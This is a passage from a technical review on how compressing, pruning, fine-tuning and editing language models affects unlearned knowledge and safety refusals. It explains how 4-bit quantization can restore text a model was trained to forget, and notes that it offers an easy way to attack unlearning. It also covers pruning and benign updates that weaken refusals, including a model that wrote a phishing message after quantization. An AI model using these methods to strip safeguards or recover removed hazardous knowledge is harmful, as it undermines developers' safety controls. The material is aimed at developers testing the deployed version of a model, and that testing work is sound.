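Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the results in both directions, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect, and halving them roughly halved it. The direction of the change therefore depends on the errors that one quantization method makes in one model. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't noticeably change either model. The format that most reduced the models' ability to predict ordinary text left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the first test almost unchanged, so a general quality check can't identify the risky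 copies.

Single examples are even less informative. Depending on the model, 3% to 10% of replies changed between harmful and harmless after 8-bit rounding, although the overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit rounding. This shows that a refusal can disappear, but a few such cases would occur even if quantization had no overall effect. The paper's claim that rounding systematically weakens refusal doesn't hold for the models Kaya tested.

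The results for pruning are less encouraging. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that deleting 10% to 20% of the smallest weights severely destabilized refusals. Dhoka and colleagues scored models on refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones, so a model that always refuses gets 50%. Removing layers left the four models with only 29% to 64% of their original margin above 50%.

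A developer can also prune for safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), repeated, selective pruning reduced unsafe replies to about 4% in two Mistral models of 12 and 23 billion parameters while preserving their overall usefulness. By contrast, removing 3% of parameters uniformly in one pass from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model cut its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and made it only modestly safer. The selective method works because it targets parameters linked to unsafe replies, unlike ordinary compression tools.

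### How rounding brings back forgotten text

Quantization can also undo unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. Across unlearning methods that also protect the retain set, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

The table shows how closely models reproduced the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each unlearning method combines a way of forgetting with a way of protecting the retain set, either training on it or keeping the model's outputs on it close to the original model's.

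| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, original outputs | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, original outputs | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained on the retain set alone | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The last row is the most important comparison. Rounding a model that never trained on the books didn't make it any better at reciting them, so the unlearned models must still have contained the text. On the news articles, two more advanced 4-bit methods had the same effect as simple rounding.

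In the four-weight example above, suppose unlearning changes the second weight from 0.31 to 0.33. At 8 bits, the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, so the change survives. At 4 bits, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. To survive, a change only has to cross a boundary between two rounded values. A change from 0.34 to 0.36 would survive at 4 bits because the values round to 0.3 and 0.4, although Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the spacing between rounded values.

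Few weights cross a rounding boundary, because unlearning usually takes very small steps to protect the model's other knowledge. If a typical change is 0.0001 and the rounded values are 0.1 apart, only about one weight in a thousand will cross. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly reports that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. The rounded model is therefore nearly identical to a rounded copy of the original, which still contains knowledge of the books.

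Quantization can restore material a model was trained to forget, and a developer who tests only the full-precision model would miss this. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that quantization is one of the easiest ways to attack unlearning, since it requires neither the forgotten material nor further training. Someone could even undo the unlearning by accident while quantizing the model to fit on a laptop.

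### Making unlearning survive

Changing the weights more is the obvious remedy, but it also does more damage. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, takes larger steps only in the parts of the model that most affect the loss on the forget set. With NPO and retain-set training, it reduced the 4-bit model's score for reciting the books from 66.0 to 0, but the score for questions about the retain set also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. Combined with gradient ascent, SURE lowered the full-precision model's TruthfulQA score from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the settings.

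Later methods try to make unlearning survive quantization with less damage to the model. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which concentrates the changes so that more of them survive rounding. With NPO on the Harry Potter books, this raised the 4-bit model's score for retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1. QUAIL instead penalizes the model during unlearning until its outputs differ from the original's by a set margin. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weight settings where the material stays unlearned at nearby settings too, so that a small shift from rounding doesn't bring it back.

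Some methods designed for other purposes hold up fairly well too. After 4-bit rounding, a model treated with Di Gennaro and colleagues' MASC still reproduced almost none of the books. Its score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from about 19 to 29, a partial recovery that remained below the 35 of a rounded model that had never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on either these datasets or WMDP's hazardous questions, though the method somewhat reduces general ability.

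Surviving quantization doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, so a relearning test remains necessary.

### Testing the version that users run

Compression tools determine what to change by its numerical effect on the model and don't distinguish hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge. The developer of the hypothetical phone assistant therefore needs to repeat the forget, retain and safety tests on the compressed model. These tests should cover paraphrased questions, rare facts such as which medicines are dangerous to combine, and both harmless and harmful requests.

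An 8-bit copy is a useful comparison because it shows how many answers change when the model is barely altered. If the 4-bit copy answers 10% of the questions differently from the original and the 8-bit copy answers 9% differently, most of those differences may be due to chance. A consistent rise in harmful answers is more worrying than the number of answers that change.

Developers who publish a model's parameters can't test every compressed version that other people will make, but they can test the most common 4-bit formats before release and publish the results for each one. Anyone who makes a new compressed version should rerun those tests, even if it takes up the same amount of memory as a version that passed.

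## Updating facts without losing others

Facts change after a developer releases a model. The simplest way to update the hypothetical phone assistant is to add an entry to an outside database, but anything it must know without a lookup has to be stored in its parameters. Training it on the new warning about the painkiller and the blood thinner could overwrite dosages it learned earlier. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by changing only the parameters that the model uses much more for a new fact than for ordinary text.

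### How a memory layer works

In an ordinary model, every MLP weight takes part in processing every token, so a change made for one fact can affect any text. Lin and colleagues replaced the MLP in one of their model's 22 layers with a memory layer, which is a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers learned in training. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the slots whose keys match it best and returns a weighted average of their values, with closer matches getting more weight.

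The layer has four heads, and each picks 32 slots per token, so most of the table is unused for any one token. Training can leave the unused slots unchanged. But updating every slot that a new fact used still made the model forget a lot, probably because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge.

They therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words typical of one document but rare in others. The score of a slot is

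score = (reads of this slot / all reads in the batch) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

where B is a number of batches of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and b is how many of those batches use the slot.

Suppose a batch about the new drug warning makes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 40 of them, but 990 of the 1,000 ordinary batches also use it. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.004 × log(1,001/991), or about 0.00004. A second slot accounts for only 10 reads, but just 4 ordinary batches use it, so its score is 0.001 × log(1,001/5), or about 0.0053. The second slot scores about 130 times as high, although the batch reads it less often.

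Training then changes only the values of the top-ranked slots and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Changing 500 slots was enough for the model to learn single facts. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical fact involves 100 to 500 slots, and the model learned some facts when training changed only 25.

### Learning a thousand facts in a row

Lin and colleagues compared sparse updates with two common ways of training a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction for each weight matrix:

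new weights = W + B × A

B and A are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, but a rank-16 correction to it needs only 65,536 numbers. The correction still affects every text the model processes.

The models learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA questions one at a time. Each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact, which makes forgetting likely because the model does not practise any other facts. Scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse updates. The models with sparse updates learned at least as much about the new facts as the others.

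These losses are relative to a low starting score, apparently about 0.14 out of 1, so the ordinary model had few correct answers to lose. The methods also used different optimizers, the rules that turn an error into a parameter change. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, while sparse updates used the simpler SGD. With SGD, one LoRA run lost only about a third of its score on the old questions, but it also learned fewer new facts. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three methods used AdamW, so the optimizer doesn't explain the whole difference.

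In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Models trained with full fine-tuning or LoRA could answer questions about the passages as well as those trained with sparse updates, but they again lost more of their older abilities.

A lack of capacity can't explain losses this large. If each of the 1,000 new facts took 50 bits, together they would take 50,000 bits, or about 25,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Even a full model would have to lose only a tiny fraction of its knowledge to store them, so full fine-tuning must have overwritten far more than necessary.

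The memory layer adds about a billion parameters (a million slots of 1,024 numbers each). But when Lin and colleagues fully fine-tuned the memory model, it forgot much more than with sparse updates, so the added capacity wasn't enough to protect old knowledge without restricting which parameters could change.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Few released models have memory layers, so a developer would usually have to add them. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. They first trained the new layers on general conversations, then trained the model on four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

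| Model | Medical exam (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse, memory added beside the MLPs | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Same, with trainable memory strength | 37.8 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| Sparse, memory in place of the MLPs | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Sparse updates again caused the least forgetting, but here the model also learned less from them. That may explain some of the advantage, because a LoRA run stopped at 36.9% on the medical exam might also have forgotten little. Lin and colleagues had compared many settings of each method and found that sparse updates gave the better trade-off, but Gupta and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison. The version that replaced some of the model's MLPs with memory also ended up forgetting much more than the versions that kept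 them all, though Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how much of that loss came before the medical training.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same four researchers, also found less forgetting with sparse updates on the same Qwen model. It isn't an independent replication of their later work. The best way to rank the slots differed between the two question sets, so a developer would have to test the ranking on their own data.

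### When new facts overwrite each other

Protecting a model's original knowledge doesn't ensure that later updates will preserve earlier ones. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught a model to inflect words in seven languages in sequence, from Northern Sami to Amharic. The model is large, with 125 billion parameters plus a 51-billion-parameter N-gram memory that resembles Engram. Wu tested three versions of training: one changed only the memory rows that each language's examples used, one kept updating a single LoRA correction, and one added a new LoRA correction to the weights for each language.

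Changing only the memory barely changed the model's performance on general mathematics and code. But by the end, its loss on the six earlier languages had risen by an average of 0.305 since it learned them. The average rise was 0.300 with a single LoRA correction and 0.157 with separate corrections.

The seven languages together changed just 0.21% of the memory's rows, so it wasn't short of them. Each run of tokens determines which rows the model reads, so a later language that shares a run with an earlier one has to change the same rows. Two different runs can also lead to the same row by chance. Wu proves that if later training changes none of the rows a text uses, the model's output for that text stays exactly the same. All the forgetting in this version therefore came through shared rows. Wu ran each version only once, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

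### What LoRA protects

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the benefit depends on what the model is learning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code with LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 for full fine-tuning. When models were trained on mathematics, high-rank LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

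A model can forget less and still end up less accurate. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million parameters, on several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned model had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had initially learned the tasks better.

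A developer can also add a penalty to LoRA training for changing weights that older material depends on. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) estimates which weights these are from the curvature of the loss on a sample of that material. A stronger penalty reduces forgetting but slows or limits learning. The method protected old knowledge better when the sample covered a wider range of material, so it is limited by the sample's coverage, much like unlearning with a retain set.

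### Mixing old text into the new

A simpler remedy is to include some of the original training text in the update. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps across 1,500 fine-tuning runs in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as legal documents, emails and medical papers. They used 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text, and the original text made up 0% to 5% of the mixture.

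Their measure of forgetting is the rise in the loss on the original kind of text. It follows this formula:

rise in loss = A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens available, and p is the share of old text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. More new text increases forgetting because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. Larger models forget less, as do models trained on a larger share of old text. The formula predicted the final loss with an average error of about 0.5%.

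For full-length medical papers, the fitted constants are A = 329, B = 474, α = 0.69, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. With 30 million new tokens, the first part of the formula gives the following values.

| Parameters | No old text | 1% old text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.030 | 0.009 |

The larger model forgets about one-eleventh as much as the smaller one, and adding 1% old text reduces either model's forgetting by a factor of 3.3. In the formula, that 1% has the same effect as making the model 5.7 times larger. The remaining 0.06 hardly depends on model size or old text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training with larger steps than at the end of pretraining.

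They suggest that small models forget more because these models have to divide their capacity between old and new material, but overwriting better explains most of what the models lost when trained without old text. Including old text barely affected how well they learned the new material, and sometimes it even helped. If the models had been full, keeping more old knowledge should have left less room for the new, so they could evidently hold most of both.

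Larger models still forget less, perhaps because training them on one subject disturbs fewer of the parameters that other subjects need, as Huang and colleagues found for pretraining. The training settings may also explain part of the trend. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned the two largest models with steps about a third as large as those for the other three, and smaller steps alone can reduce forgetting.

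A model's average score on general text can also hide the loss of particular facts. In one of their runs, 1% of old text came to only about 600,000 tokens. A random sample of that size may preserve grammar and common knowledge but contain none of the phone assistant's older dosages. The assistant's developer should therefore deliberately add those dosages to the mixture, in varied wording. Someone updating a downloaded model often doesn't have the original training text and has to find a substitute.

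### Editing a fact directly

Knowledge editing updates a particular fact by calculating a change to the weights instead of using ordinary training. The best-known early methods are ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT (2023). Both treat part of an MLP as a store that maps a key to a value. If the fact is who holds an office, the key is the list of numbers the model has computed for that office, and the value leads the model to output the person's name. If W is the weight matrix, k the key and v the value, then W × k = v.

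To change the answer, the developer needs new weights that turn the same key into a different value. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, give the ROME update in a simplified form:

change = (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The rest spreads this difference over the weights in proportion to the numbers in the key.

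Suppose W has only two weights, (3, 1), and the key for a country's health minister is (1, 2). The current value is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the developer wants 10. Adding 5 × (1, 2) / 5 = (1, 2) to the weights makes them (4, 3), and the value becomes 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. But if the key for the finance minister is (1, 1), the finance minister's value also rises, from 4 to 7, which the developer did not intend. A fact with the key (2, −1) keeps its value of 5 because its key is at a right angle to the change.

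MEMIT edits many facts at once, spreads the changes over several layers and tries to limit such side effects. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its update for a first batch of edits as

change = (V₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀ K₀ᵀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of V₁ are their new values. K₀ contains keys for knowledge to preserve, usually taken from 100,000 facts on Wikipedia. The update balances getting the new facts right against disturbing the old ones.

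AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a restriction. It allows only changes that satisfy

change × K₀ = 0

so the values of the preserved keys stay the same however large the change is. It also penalizes large changes and any disturbance of earlier edits.

In the example, protecting the finance minister's key (1, 1) means that the two numbers in the change must add up to zero. Ignoring the penalties, the required change is (−5, 5), and the new weights are (−2, 6). The health minister's value is now 10 and the finance minister's is still 4. However, the fact with the key (2, −1), which the developer forgot to protect, drops from 5 to −10. If the developer protected that key too, no edit would be possible, because two weights allow only two independent directions and the protected keys would use both. A real layer has thousands of directions, but the free ones can still run out. AlphaEdit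 also treats directions as free if the preserved keys use them only slightly, so its protection is approximate.

### Testing a change of minister

Suppose Ana Silva replaces Tom Reed as health minister of an invented country. The developer edits the model and asks it the following questions.

| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Who is the health minister? | Ana Silva |
| Paraphrase | Who runs the health ministry? | Ana Silva |
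| Consequence | Where was the health minister born? | Silva's birthplace |
| Unrelated fact | Who is the finance minister? | The same person as before |

The edit may work on the first question but fail on the second if the paraphrase produces a different key. The third question requires the model to combine the new fact with Silva's birthplace, which it may not know. Answering with Reed's birthplace would show that the edit changed the model's direct answer but not the inferences it draws from the fact. The fourth question checks for the side effect in the example above. A careful developer would also ask who the previous health minister was, since the edit shouldn't erase the fact that Reed held the post.

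Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Edits (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Related facts, before (%) | Related facts, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
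| GPT-J (6 billion) | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |

AlphaEdit changed the intended facts reliably but damaged related ones in every model. It still did much better than MEMIT, which succeeded on 66% of edits and scored 52% on related facts in Fang and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The damage to related facts was greatest in the smallest model, but it didn't shrink steadily with model size, as the largest model lost more than the two in between.

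### Why reported success rates are too high

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing works much less well when a model has to answer questions normally. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. The paper tested six methods, not including AlphaEdit, and single edits to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model corrected an average of 38.5% of its wrong answers.

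Most of the gap comes from how the earlier studies scored answers. Many of them fed the model the correct answer token by token as it responded. If the correct answer was "Ana Silva" and the edited model began with "Tom", the software replaced "Tom" with "Ana" before the model predicted the next word. The model could then get half marks for "Silva", though a real user would have seen the wrong name.

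The earlier tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. One edited model should have stopped at "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the test would have ignored. When Yang and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 78% to 56%.

Results were far worse after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The average success rate was about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT fell almost to zero. Knowledge of unrelated facts collapsed as well. In a smaller test with MEMIT, later batches of edits quickly destroyed earlier ones. A simple fine-tuning method did best, with success rates of 23% to 53% on the three models tested, but it too damaged most unrelated facts.

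AlphaEdit remains effective over more edits. Suresh and Hariharan made up to 10,000 edits with it and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 but deteriorated after about 5,000. However, the CounterFact scores probably overstate how useful the edited models would be, because preferring the new answer to the old one is easier than giving the new answer in full. The scores also don't show whether a model can work out the consequences of an edit, which Yang and colleagues did not test either.

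The models hadn't run out of total capacity. At 50 bits each, 5,000 facts need about 125,000 parameters, or roughly 0.01% of a billion-parameter model. Overwriting explains the early failures of ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit's later decline may be partly due to running out of directions it can change safely, since it writes all its edits to a few layers. Retraining the whole model on the same facts could still succeed.

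### When an update weakens refusals

A model can also lose its safety behaviour during an update unrelated to safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken this behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful material does.

One likely reason is that harmless examples nearly always show the model answering. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, so that refusing is nine times as likely as answering. If fine-tuning makes answering ten times as likely relative to refusing, the refusal rate drops to 47%. The model's general tendency to answer has become stronger, but it hasn't lost any information about which requests are dangerous. This would be overwriting, which could also happen in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

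Directly editing large numbers of facts can also make a model's refusals less reliable. Suresh and Hariharan found this when they tested edited models on XSTest, which examines when a model refuses. The same edits lowered scores on tests of reading and common sense, so the weaker refusals may be part of general damage to the models and not a specific effect on safety training.

Some safety training survives later updates better than others. Retraining on harmless data disabled the circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' model, whereas the refusals that Peleg and colleagues trained with JensUn++ held up relatively well. Those refusals covered only a few chosen topics, so the result may not apply to harmful requests in general.

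The methods for protecting facts might also protect refusals, but only if the developer includes refusals in the material to preserve. If that material is one per cent of ordinary web text, it will contain hardly any examples of an assistant declining a request. Sparse memory updates have the same weakness. If the ordinary text used to rank memory slots contains no dangerous requests, the slots that help the model refuse them will rank as unimportant, and training may overwrite them. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues measured refusals, so their low rates of forgetting don't show whether safety behaviour is preserved.

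The developer of the phone assistant could test whether overwriting caused the weaker refusals by repeating the medical update with some of the original safety examples mixed in. The developer should also check that the assistant still answers harmless questions about safe doses, because too many refusals in the mixture could make it refuse those too.
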